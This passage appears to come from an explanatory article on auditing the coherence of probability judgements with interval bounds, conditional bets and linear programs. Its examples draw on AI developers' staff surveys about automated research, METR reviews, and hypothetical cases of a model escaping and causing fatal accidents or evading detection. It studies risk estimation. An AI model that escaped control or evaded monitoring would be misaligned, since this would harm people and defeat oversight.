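A stricter test requires every endpoint of every interval to be reachable, meaning that some coherent set of point estimates inside the intervals includes it. Suppose a questionnaire contains the same question in two opposite wordings, and an employee puts the probability of A in [0.2, 0.9] and the probability of "not A" in [0.3, 0.6]. These intervals are consistent, since both probabilities could be 0.5. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, so her second answer puts P(A) between 0.4 and 0.7. The endpoints 0.2 and 0.9 are therefore unreachable, and the auditor can tighten the interval for P(A) to [0.4, 0.7].

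The same correction follows from her prices. She will sell a ticket on "not A" for 60 cents. If A happens, she keeps the 60 cents, and if it doesn't, she pays out a dollar and loses 40 cents overall. Buying a ticket on A for 40 cents would give her the same result, so she is already willing to pay 40 cents for A, although she named only 20. Likewise, buying "not A" for 30 cents is the same as selling A for 70.

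This mistake is milder than a sure loss because nobody can be certain of taking money from her, but she has overlooked what her own answers imply. Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of such prices, calls interval assessments coherent only if they pass the stricter test. For point estimates, the two tests are the same.

### The linear program for intervals

As before, the auditor lists the atoms and gives each an unknown probability xᵢ. Let vᵢⱼ be 1 if event j happens in atom i and 0 if it does not, and let lⱼ and uⱼ be the lower and upper ends of the answer to question j. The constraints are:

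- Every xᵢ is at least 0, and together they add up to 1.
- For each question j, the sum of vᵢⱼxᵢ over all the atoms is at least lⱼ and at most uⱼ.

If some solution exists, the intervals are consistent. The auditor then minimizes and maximizes the probability of each event, as for a skipped question. This takes two more linear programs per question and gives the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with all the intervals. A missing answer can be treated as an interval from 0 to 1, which adds no constraint because every probability already lies in that range.

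The employee who gave 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.45 for "A or B" and 0.08 for C fell 0.03 short of coherence. Suppose she meant each answer only to within half a percentage point. The upper ends of her intervals for A and B then add up to 0.51 and the lower ends for the other two add up to 0.52, so the intervals are still inconsistent and she still faces a sure loss of 1 cent.

With a full percentage point of slack on either side, the intervals become consistent, but the program cuts each of them in half:

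| Question | Her interval | Reachable part |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| B | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| A or B | 0.44 to 0.46 | 0.44 to 0.45 |
| C | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.08 |

Wider ranges pass the coherence check more easily. If she had given only ranges of 20 percentage points, like the bands in some staff surveys, nobody would have found the problem.

A linear program treats the answer "below 50%" as [0, 0.5], which includes 50% itself. Suppose an employee puts replacement at 50% or more and success at week-long tasks below 50%. Replacement requires success at those tasks, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The program will still report that her answers are consistent, with both events at exactly 50%. Her second answer excludes 50%, so the auditor should check whether a solution exists only at such a limit.

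### Bounds on the panel's answer

The bounds below are calculated from the published counts, but neither Anthropic nor METR published the bounds themselves. They rest on three assumptions: a tick means that the respondent's probability lies somewhere in that box, "likely" and "already possible" both mean at least 50%, and all 16 people had the same event in mind. The last assumption is generous, because Anthropic asked each respondent about replacing a researcher in their own area of work.

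One person's opinion does not logically constrain another's, so the highest possible panel mean is the mean of the upper ends, and the lowest is the mean of the lower ends. For METR's count, the highest is (15 × 0.5 + 1) / 16 = 0.53.

| Answers | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| First answers: 11 below 50%, 5 at 50% or more | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Anthropic's final count: 16 below 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
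| METR's count: 15 below 50%, 1 missing | 0 | 0.53 |
| Hypothetical: 15 below 1%, 1 missing | 0 | 0.07 |
| Hypothetical: 16 below 1% | 0 | 0.01 |

Anthropic's miscount barely affects the bounds, moving the upper one from 0.50 to 0.53, because the answer boxes were so wide. If the 15 respondents had been able to tick "below 1%" and had done so, the missing answer would account for 0.0625 of an upper bound of 0.072, making that bound seven times what a full set of answers would give. (The median would stay at or below 1% whatever the sixteenth person thought.) An auditor who gets Anthropic to offer finer boxes should therefore also try harder to collect missing answers.

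The follow-up changed the headline result from 11 out of 16 to 16 out of 16, but the bounds before and after it overlap widely. For example, a panel mean of 30% fits both the first and final answers. Anthropic's conversations mainly removed the lower bound of 0.16, the only part of the result that suggested danger.

The final answers are consistent with the staff putting the chance of replacement anywhere from near zero to almost 50%. An outsider therefore cannot tell from this survey whether they thought it was below 5%, for example.

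### A risk that nobody asked about

One of METR's objections would have applied even with finer boxes. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low because the model could not replace researchers. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers. AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze all the results while humans still chose the direction. Progress could then become fast enough to cause the dangers Anthropic had described.

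A simple example has one respondent and three events: the model can replace an entry-level researcher, AI dramatically accelerates research, and automated research leads to a catastrophe. The bounds on the probability of a catastrophe depend on which of the other two events it requires.

| Premise | Her answer on replacement | Sharpest bounds on a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe requires replacement | Below 50% | 0 to 0.50 |
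| A catastrophe requires replacement | Below 1% | 0 to 0.01 |
| A catastrophe requires only acceleration | Below 50% | 0 to 1 |
| A catastrophe requires only acceleration | Below 1% | 0 to 1 |

In the last two rows, one atom combines acceleration and a catastrophe with no replacement. Putting all the probability on this atom fits her answer, even if she ruled out replacement completely. The bounds of 0 and 1 mean only that her answer does not constrain the probability of a catastrophe, not that she or METR thinks one likely. If she were also asked about acceleration and gave it a probability of at most 3%, the probability of a catastrophe could not exceed 3% either.

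Respondents to the survey estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. These figures do not limit the probability of dramatic acceleration, because no rule of logic connects one person's output with the pace of a whole field. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it argued that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling each person's productivity. That may well be right, but it is a judgement that an auditor would have to enter as a separate constraint.

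METR raised a similar problem about other sciences. Anthropic's rating covered automated research in any field, while the survey covered only AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early warning for the rest. If no other field can be automated before AI research, an upper limit on the probability of automated AI research also applies to the other fields. Without that premise, the survey doesn't narrow the bounds for biology or weapons research from 0 and 1. METR thought the premise was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

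### Tick-box ranges, betting intervals and credible intervals

The calculations above treat every range as lower and upper limits on a probability. Whether an auditor may do this depends on what the respondent meant by the range.

A respondent who ticks a box may well have an exact figure in mind, such as 3%, but the tick shows only which interval contains it. The survey's designer chose the endpoints, so the respondent is not at fault if no coherent set of probabilities reaches one of them. But passing the coherence test also proves less than it would with exact figures. Suppose a respondent ticks "below 50%" both for a model escaping and for a model escaping and then killing someone. The intervals are consistent, but her actual figures could be 2% for the escape and 5% for the killing, which are incoherent because the killing requires the escape.

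With a betting interval, the respondent chooses the ends herself and doesn't need to have an exact figure. She may be willing to buy a ticket for 1 cent and sell it for 20 cents, and have no view about prices in between. If her betting intervals are consistent, she faces no sure loss, and there are no exact figures behind them left to check. An unreachable end is her own oversight, because her other prices already commit her to buying for more, or selling for less, than she stated.

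A credible interval is a range that probably contains an unknown quantity. Suppose the developer asks an employee what fraction of attacks on a safeguard will succeed next year, and she gives a central 80% interval of [0.01, 0.20]. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the fraction is below 0.01, an 80% chance that it is between 0.01 and 0.20, and a 10% chance that it is above 0.20.

Her prevision for this fraction is also her probability that an attack picked at random will succeed. The auditor finds the lowest possible prevision by putting each portion of probability at its lowest allowed value, with 10% at 0, 80% at 0.01 and 10% at 0.20. This gives 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.028. Putting each portion at its highest allowed value, with 10% at 0.01, 80% at 0.20 and 10% at 1, gives 0.001 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.261. Her prevision can therefore lie anywhere from 0.028 to 0.261.

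An auditor might mistake her credible interval, [0.01, 0.20], for a betting interval. If she also said that a random attack had a 25% chance of succeeding, the auditor would then wrongly call her answers incoherent, because 0.25 lies outside the interval. If she instead said 2%, the auditor would miss a real incoherence, because no distribution with that credible interval has a mean that low.

Much of the upper bound comes from the 10% chance that the fraction is above 0.20, because she hasn't said how far above it could be. If she added that at most half of all attacks could succeed, the upper bound would fall from 0.261 to 0.211. For rare disasters, this part of the distribution can matter more than the rest, but an 80% interval doesn't show how probability is spread within it.

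### What later surveys and reviews found

In Anthropic's next survey, of 18 people on Claude Mythos Preview, one respondent thought the model already qualified as a replacement and four gave it a 50% chance. If we assume the other 13 all put the chance below 50%, the panel mean lies between 0.14 and 0.53. The lower bound stayed above zero this time because nobody went back to the respondents with high answers. The results are consistent with the model not being a replacement, as Anthropic judged, but also with a panel that thought it about as likely as not to be one.

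By then Anthropic was using a threshold that also covered acceleration. A model would cross it if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for instance by doubling the pace. Anthropic's index of model abilities had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI doing research, and reported a "moderate decrease" in its confidence that the threshold was still out of reach.

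A survey outside Anthropic gives some support to METR's doubts about calibration. In May METR (2026) reported that technical workers thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and that they expected a multiple of 2.5 a year later. The answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 3% of respondents for anomalies. But it had tentative reasons to think the figures were too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew that perceived gains had differed from actual gains in the past. A first look at people's public output also suggested that the largest estimates were exaggerated.

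METR's tests through the summer were evidence against full replacement. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 hard software tasks, but they were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated AI research in that report, so staff answers about "the threshold" from February and August may concern different events. By September Anthropic was calling the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the model as "far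 from substituting" for its researchers and found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. But by then Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work by Anthropic's own measure, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

METR re-examined the August rating in November, after extensive access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

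Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the accompanying study's estimate as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. The true figure could lie outside this interval. And if AI is responsible for most of the acceleration but not all of it, AI alone may not have doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless concluded, from the study and from Anthropic's policy, that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can't easily settle the point because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a note on redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

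METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, a judgement it had formed in September with less access to Anthropic's data. It also found that a roughly twofold acceleration was already under way. Anthropic's February survey could not have detected this combination.

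## A football tournament and a rare accident: conditional estimates

Anthropic asked in its February survey whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher given improvements to the software around it. Questions like this call for a conditional estimate, which is the probability of one event assuming another happens. Such estimates are common in risk work because most serious accidents happen only when several things go wrong in turn, and different people understand different steps. A security engineer may know how likely a model is to escape to an outside computer but not what it would do there. A colleague who studies model behaviour may be able to judge what it would do but not how likely it is to escape. The developer can ask that colleague "if a model escaped, how likely is a fatal accident?" without making her guess the chance of escape.

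Conditional estimates fit into the same linear program as other answers. But if the condition might have probability zero, the usual test can pass answers that plainly contradict each other, and this happens easily with rare accidents.

### Bets with a refund

In the earlier example, E is a model escaping in the coming year, and K is an escaped model causing a fatal accident in that year. K requires E, so the atoms are no escape, an escape without a fatal accident, and an escape with one.

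De Finetti's theory treats a conditional estimate as the fair price of a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Suppose an employee's probability for K given E is 0.25. She then considers 25 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a model escapes and causes an accident, pays nothing if a model escapes without causing one, and refunds her 25 cents if no model escapes. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2013), in *Conditional random quantities and compounds of conditionals*, treat such a ticket as a quantity with three possible values: 1, 0 and the price itself.

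A ticket on the statement "either no model escapes, or an escaped model causes an accident" would pay $1 if no model escaped, whereas this ticket would be refunded. If the employee gives an escape a 2% chance, the statement has a probability of 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.985. A respondent who misreads the question as being about this statement will give an answer near 1, however likely she thinks an escaped model is to cause an accident.

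The same kind of ticket works for any random quantity. A person's *conditional prevision* for a quantity given an event is her fair price for a ticket that pays the quantity if the event happens and refunds the price if it does not. If the employee gives an accident a probability of 0.005 and expects 40 deaths if it happens, she expects 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 deaths from such accidents overall.

If P(E) is above zero, her prices for ordinary tickets determine her price for the conditional one. Buying the conditional ticket for 25 cents has the same result as swapping a quarter of a ticket on E for a ticket on K. Either way, she gains 75 cents if there is an accident, loses 25 cents if there is an escape without one, and breaks even if there is no escape. The swap is fair only if P(K) = 0.25 × P(E). In general, P(K given E) is P(E and K) divided by P(E). Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013),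 in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, prove that no other value is coherent when P(E) is above zero.

The auditor can therefore enter a conditional estimate of 0.25 as the equation P(E and K) − 0.25 × P(E) = 0. Both probabilities are sums over atoms, so the equation is linear.

### Who wins the tournament?

Walley and colleagues use a football example to show what conditional estimates can add. Teams X, Y and Z play each other once. A win earns two points and a draw one, and the team with the most points wins the tournament. Goals scored break a tie, and if the teams are still level, the organisers draw lots. Each of the three matches can end in three ways, so there are 27 possible sets of results.

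A person thinks team Z is the weakest and teams X and Y are about equal. She gives a probability to each of the 27 possible combinations of match results. Her probabilities add up to 1, so they are coherent. The points table then determines where team X finishes in most of these cases.

| Outcomes | Number | Total probability | Does X win the tournament? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X has the most points | 7 | 0.325 | Yes |
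| X ties for the most points | 5 | 0.205 | Depends on the tie-break |
| Another team has more points than X | 15 | 0.470 | No |

X's chance of winning is lowest if X loses every tie-break and highest if it wins them all, so the sharpest bounds are 0.325 and 0.325 + 0.205 = 0.53.

To narrow them, she estimates X's chance of winning in each of the five tied cases. She knows little about how many goals each team will score, so she gives intervals. The table lists the results of X against Y, X against Z and Y against Z, each for the team named first.

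| Results | Probability | X's chance in the tie-break | Contribution to X's overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, win, loss | 0.040 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.0240 to 0.0400 |
| Draw, draw, draw | 0.035 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.0350 |
| Draw, win, win | 0.070 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.0175 to 0.0525 |
| Win, loss, win | 0.040 | 0.40 to 0.65 | 0.0160 to 0.0260 |
| Win, draw, loss | 0.020 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.0130 to 0.0160 |
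| Total | 0.205 | | 0.0705 to 0.1695 |

Adding the 0.325 from the outright wins gives bounds of 0.3955 and 0.4945, the same figures that Walley and colleagues report. This calculation uses the *law of total probability*. If a set of cases covers every possibility without overlap, you can find an event's probability by multiplying the probability of each case by the probability of the event given that case, then adding the results.

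The new intervals are vague, and the one for three draws contains no information, yet together they cut the width of the bounds from 0.205 to 0.099. Each interval applies only to a case with a probability of a few percent, so even a wide one adds little uncertainty to the total. Follow-up questions about three draws and draw–win–win would help most, because each of these cases accounts for 0.035 of the remaining 0.099. Better information on the last case in the table would hardly matter. An auditor could choose follow-up questions about a chain of risks in the same way.

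No linear program was needed here, because the conditions are atoms and the person gave each of them a probability. This is rarely true of staff questionnaires, where the conditions may overlap and often nobody has estimated how likely they are.

### A contradiction that costs nothing

Suppose an employee gives a probability of 0.6 to an accident (K) given that a model escapes (E), and later gives 0.5 to no accident given E. If a model escapes, there either is an accident or there isn't, so the two answers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. She has given no estimate for E itself.

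The auditor enters both answers as equations. Let x₁ be the probability of no escape, x₂ the probability of an escape without an accident, and x₃ the probability of an escape with an accident.

- K given E: x₃ = 0.6(x₂ + x₃)
- No accident given E: x₂ = 0.5(x₂ + x₃)
- All atoms together: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1

Adding the first two equations gives x₂ + x₃ = 1.1(x₂ + x₃), which is true only if x₂ + x₃ = 0. The equations therefore have a solution, in which x₁ = 1 and an escape is impossible. The equations for both conditional answers then reduce to 0 = 0, so the employee passes the test.

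The betting test fails in the same way. At her own prices, she buys a ticket on K given E for 60 cents and a ticket on "no accident" given E for 50 cents. If a model escapes, exactly one of the tickets pays $1, so she loses 10 cents. If no model escapes, she gets all her money back, so there is no sure loss.

Walley and colleagues therefore use a stricter test. A *uniform loss* is a combination of accepted conditional bets that loses money whenever any of them takes effect. The employee's two tickets are an example, since she loses 10 cents in both atoms where a model escapes. Ordinary bets always take effect, so for them a uniform loss is the same as a sure loss. The two tests therefore give the same result for a questionnaire without conditional questions.

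If the employee also gave E a positive probability, the auditor could turn her uniform loss into a sure loss. Suppose she gives E a probability of 0.01. The auditor also sells her a tenth of a ticket on E for 0.1 cents. If a model escapes, this ticket pays her 10 cents, which cancels her loss on the other two. She therefore loses 0.1 cents whether or not a model escapes.

However, her sure loss is always a tenth of her probability for E, so it shrinks as the escape becomes less likely. At a probability of one in a million, she would lose a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Linear programming software usually treats violations of about that size as rounding error. An ordinary test can therefore miss an obvious contradiction about a rare accident, even if the accident's condition has a positive probability.

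A measure based on uniform loss avoids this problem. In the football example, Walley and colleagues add a claim about the two tied cases in which Y loses to Z, loss–win–loss and win–draw–loss. The person has already put X's chance at 0.60 or more in one case and 0.65 or more in the other, but now says it is at most 0.5 given that one of the two occurs. The smallest equal adjustment that makes the answers consistent is 0.05, which lowers 0.60 to 0.55 and raises 0.5 to 0.55. This adjustment stays the same however unlikely the two cases are.

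### Searching for a uniform loss

To look for a uniform loss, the auditor first rewrites every answer as one or more lower bounds on conditional probabilities. An upper bound of 0.8 on an event is the same as a lower bound of 0.2 on its opposite, so a point estimate or an interval becomes two lower bounds, one on the event and one on its opposite. An unconditional estimate is treated as conditional on an event that is certain. In the football example, the 27 point estimates and five intervals become 64 lower bounds.

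In answer *i*, the respondent gives Aᵢ a probability of at least cᵢ given Bᵢ, so she should be willing to buy the corresponding ticket for cᵢ. Her net gain is Gᵢ = Bᵢ(Aᵢ − cᵢ), where each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is 1 − cᵢ if both events happen, −cᵢ if only Bᵢ happens, and 0 if Bᵢ does not happen. The auditor chooses a stake λᵢ ≥ 0 for each ticket.

There is a uniform loss exactly when, for some positive number ε and some stakes λᵢ that are not all zero, the sum of λᵢ(Gᵢ + εBᵢ) is at most 0 in every atom. The ε term gives the respondent a small bonus on every bet that goes ahead. If she still never profits, she must have been losing before the bonus whenever a bet went ahead.

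Algorithm 1 applies this definition almost directly.

1. Fix a tiny ε. Walley and colleagues used values from 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻¹⁰, which are well below the rounding in anybody's answers.
2. Use one linear program to search for stakes that satisfy the inequality in every atom.
3. If such stakes exist, the answers are inconsistent, and the stakes are the certificate. If not, the answers are almost certainly consistent.

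For the employee who answered 0.6 and 0.5, the program has one inequality for each atom with an escape:

- With an accident: λ₁(0.4 + ε) + λ₂(−0.5 + ε) ≤ 0
- Without an accident: λ₁(−0.6 + ε) + λ₂(0.5 + ε) ≤ 0

With both stakes at 1, the left side of each inequality is −0.1 + 2ε, so the stakes work for any ε up to 0.05, and the program finds the contradiction easily.

ε must be positive, because setting it to zero would flag some coherent answers as incoherent. Someone who is certain that an escape would lead to an accident gives K given E a probability of 1. At that price, her ticket can lose money but never make any, so with ε = 0 the auditor would find a "loss" even though her opinion is coherent. With any positive ε, she would make money if an accident happened, so the auditor would find no loss.

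Algorithm 1 can fail if ε is too large. Walley and colleagues constructed six estimates about nested events, none with more than four decimal places, that look consistent at ε = 10⁻⁷ but prove inconsistent at 10⁻⁸. As a safeguard, the auditor can run the program again with ε = 0. If it finds no stakes, the estimates are definitely consistent. If it finds stakes only at ε = 0, the auditor can try a smaller positive ε or use the second algorithm.

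Algorithm 2 is exact and does not use ε. It gives each answer its own bonus τᵢ, between 0 and 1, which the respondent receives whenever Bᵢ happens.

1. Start with all the answers.
2. Choose the stakes and bonuses that make the total of the bonuses as large as possible, while keeping the sum of all λᵢGᵢ and τᵢBᵢ at or below 0 in every atom. Every bonus comes out as either 0 or 1.
3. If every bonus is 1, there is a uniform loss, and the algorithm stops.
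4. Otherwise, discard the answers with a bonus of 0, which cannot be part of any uniform loss. If no answers are left, the original answers are consistent. If some are left, go back to step 2.

The repetition matters when somebody rules out the condition. Suppose the employee also gives E a probability of 0, and therefore gives "no escape" a probability of 1. Her gain on the "no escape" ticket is 0 if no model escapes and −$1 if one does.

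| Round | Answers still included | Bonuses | What explains them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No escape: 1; K given E: 0.6; no accident given E: 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | If no model escapes, she loses nothing, so she can receive no bonus then. If one escapes, a stake of 2 on "no escape" costs her $2, which covers the other two bonuses. |
| 2 | K given E: 0.6; no accident given E: 0.5 | 1, 1 | Stakes of 20 on each cost her $2 if a model escapes, which covers both bonuses. |

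Every bonus is 1 in the second round, so the answers are inconsistent, and the auditor is left with the two that clash.

Suppose she had given only the 0 for E and the 0.6 for K given E. The first round would again discard the answer on escape. In the second round, only the ticket on K given E would be left, and she would gain on it if an accident happened. No stake could then cover a bonus, so the last answer would drop out as well. Her answers are therefore consistent, which shows that a person can be certain no model will escape and still have a coherent opinion about what an escape would lead to.

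The algorithm discards at least one answer in every round that doesn't end the search, so it solves at most as many linear programs as there are lower bounds. If the answers lead to a sure loss, it stops after the first round.

### A sequence of distributions

Giulianella Coletti, Angelo Gilio and Romano Scozzafava had already solved the problem of zero probabilities in the 1990s, by working with the probabilities of the atoms rather than with stakes. Gilio and Sanfilippo describe a version of their method:

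1. Set aside any atom in which none of the conditions happens, and look for a distribution over the other atoms that fits all the estimates. If there is none, the estimates are incoherent.
2. Otherwise, find the highest probability that each condition can have in a distribution that fits.
3. If every one of these is above zero, the estimates are coherent. If not, keep only the estimates whose conditions are stuck at zero, and start again with those.

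With only the answers 0.6 and 0.5, the auditor sets aside the atom without an escape. The other two atoms would need probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to more than 1, so the auditor finds the contradiction in the first round. If the employee also gives E a probability of 0, the first round includes all three atoms and finds a distribution that puts all the probability on "no escape". The probability of E must then be 0, so the auditor repeats the search for the two conditional answers and finds the contradiction in the second round. In effect, the second distribution represents the employee's opinions in case she is wrong about the first.

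The two methods always reach the same verdict but differ in the work involved. *From imprecise probability assessments to conditional probabilities with quasi additive classes* (Sanfilippo, 2012) extends the sequence to intervals and cites a proof that passing this test is equivalent to avoiding uniform loss. According to Pelessoni's *Some remarks on the use of the strict complementarity in checking coherence*, the methods based on distributions are very similar, and all of them solve a sequence of systems in which each solution determines the size of the next. Algorithm 1 nearly always needs only one program. It also directly produces the certificate an auditor needs when answers fail. The sequence has an advantage when answers pass, because it produces distributions that the respondent could inspect and accept or reject.

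Schervish and colleagues do not accept the stricter test. They keep sure loss as the standard, and so allow any conditional estimate when the condition has probability zero. They argue that someone who gives E a probability of 0 regards tickets on E as worthless, and should be as willing to give them away as to take them. She has therefore already agreed to lose 10 cents, or any other sum, if a model escapes. The contradictory answers of 0.6 and 0.5 commit her to nothing new, so Schervish and colleagues see no reason to call those answers incoherent.

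This is a consistent view of betting, but it works poorly for an auditor. A developer asks what would happen after an escape because the people who consider an escape impossible may be wrong. Letting those people give any answers they like defeats the purpose of asking.

### Bounds on a ratio

An auditor may also want to bound a conditional probability that nobody estimated. Suppose an employee puts the probability of K between 0.001 and 0.01, and the probability of E between 0.02 and 0.10. What bounds do these intervals place on the probability of K given E?

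Because K requires E, P(K given E) equals P(K) / P(E), which is not linear when both probabilities are unknown. The bounds here are easy to find without a linear program. The lowest value is 0.001 / 0.10 = 0.01 and the highest is 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5.

For longer questionnaires, the auditor can make the problem linear by rescaling. Divide the probability of every atom by P(E), and call the results y₁, y₂ and y₃, in the same order as before. The two atoms with an escape now add up to 1, and y₃ is the conditional probability itself. Let *t* be the sum of all three, which equals 1 / P(E). The constraints become:

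- y₂ + y₃ = 1
- y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = t
- 0.001t ≤ y₃ ≤ 0.01t
- 0.02t ≤ 1 ≤ 0.10t

All of these are linear, and so is y₃, the quantity to minimize and maximize. The last line puts *t* between 10 and 50, so y₃ lies between 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, as before. Walley and colleagues derive the same rescaled program by taking the dual of a problem about bets.

In betting terms, the employee has already accepted the lower bound of 0.01 as a price without knowing it. She is willing to buy a ticket on K for 0.1 cents and sell a hundredth of a ticket on E for 0.1 cents, so the two trades together cost her nothing. If a model escapes, she pays 1 cent, and she also collects $1 if there is an accident. If no model escapes, she neither pays nor collects anything. The two trades therefore amount to buying a ticket on K given E for 1 cent.

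The lower ends of her intervals matter more than they seem to.

| P(K) | P(E) | Sharpest bounds on P(K given E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 1 |

In the last row, she still gives an escape at most a 10% chance and an accident at most a 1% chance. These limits allow an escape to have a 1% chance and always cause an accident, or to have a 10% chance and never cause one, so the bounds on K given E are uninformative. A developer that publishes only upper limits on its risks, such as "below 1%", therefore doesn't tell readers how dangerous an escape would be.

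An auditor should also keep the original answers after computing bounds from them, because the bounds don't show which values can occur together. Multiplying the bounds on K given E by the interval for E puts P(K) anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.05, a much wider range than the 0.001 to 0.01 that the employee gave. The upper end comes from multiplying 0.5 by 0.10, but K given E can have a probability of 0.5 only if E has a probability of 0.02.

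Rescaling requires dividing by P(E), which is again a problem if P(E) can be zero. *Algorithms for Conditioning on Events of Zero Lower Probability* distinguishes three cases. If the lower bound on P(E) is positive, every distribution that fits the answers can be rescaled. If the upper bound is zero, none can. The awkward case is a lower bound of zero with a positive upper bound, where only some of the distributions can be rescaled.

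The division can be misleading. Suppose an employee is certain that if the security team detects no escape, then no model has escaped. A rescaled program returns 1 for the probability that the team detects an escape, given that one happens. This is because it considers only distributions in which an escape has a positive probability, and in all of those an undetected escape has probability 0. But she may be certain only because she thinks that models never escape, in which case she could also believe that the team would miss an escape if one did happen. The correct bounds are therefore 0 and 1, and her certainty is no evidence that the monitoring works.

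The example has the same structure as one by Walley and colleagues, who solve the bounding problem twice, once with a tiny ε and once with ε = 0. The correct lower bound always lies between the two results. Here the results are 0 and 1, which are so far apart that the auditor needs an exact algorithm, which gives 0.

### AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

These methods seem well suited to a large survey of AI forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a panel survey that regularly asks experts, highly accurate forecasters known as "superforecasters" and members of the public what they expect from AI. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. Many of the questions asked for a probability assuming either slow or rapid AI progress.

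The law of total probability gives a simple test for such answers. If the scenarios cover every possibility without overlap, a person's overall probability is an average of her probabilities under each scenario, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is. It must lie between the lowest and highest of those probabilities. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance under slow progress, 2% under moderate progress and 5% under rapid progress must give it between 1% and 5% overall. The auditor can check this without knowing her weights. If she also states them, her overall figure must equal the weighted average.

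The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the results of the ninth wave. It defines an AI catastrophe as one in which AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

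These figures are not enough to run the test. The summary contains no overall probability of an AI catastrophe to compare with them, and no figure for anything between slow and rapid progress. It also reports medians across a group, and these can violate the law of total probability even if each member's estimates satisfy it.

The scenarios also may not cover every possibility. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Many outcomes could fall between the two. LEAP's first wave also had a moderate scenario, and the question was which of the three would be "best matching the general level of AI progress" at the end of 2030. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario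 assumes a lot of progress, and that respondents had no way to choose stagnation. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one.

Murphy's reading assigns every future to whichever of the three descriptions fits it best. This makes the test possible, because the scenarios then cover everything and, apart from ties, do not overlap. But if a respondent takes "if progress is slow" to mean that the slow description comes true in detail, the scenarios leave out most possible futures. Her overall estimate could then fall outside the range of her scenario estimates without being incoherent.

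The weights are also hard to read as probabilities, because respondents in the first wave predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. As Bouchard points out, someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure of it. The institute later reworded its report to stop presenting these shares as plain probabilities.

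A rough calculation shows how weights could narrow the range of possible overall estimates. Suppose a person puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% under slow progress, 10% under rapid progress, and somewhere between the two under moderate progress. Without weights, her overall probability could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. If she also gives slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress, her overall probability must be between 3.8% and 7.8%. The 28% and 23% come from the average predicted shares in the first wave, but the person is hypothetical and these bounds don't apply to the panel.

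Respondents may also read a scenario question as one about causes. The law of total probability applies to what a respondent expects on learning that progress was rapid, including whatever tends to come with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition. If she instead imagines speeding up AI while everything else stays the same, her estimates for the scenarios need not average to her overall estimate. The institute encourages this causal reading by describing the difference between the scenarios as a way to partly identify the additional risk from rapid progress.

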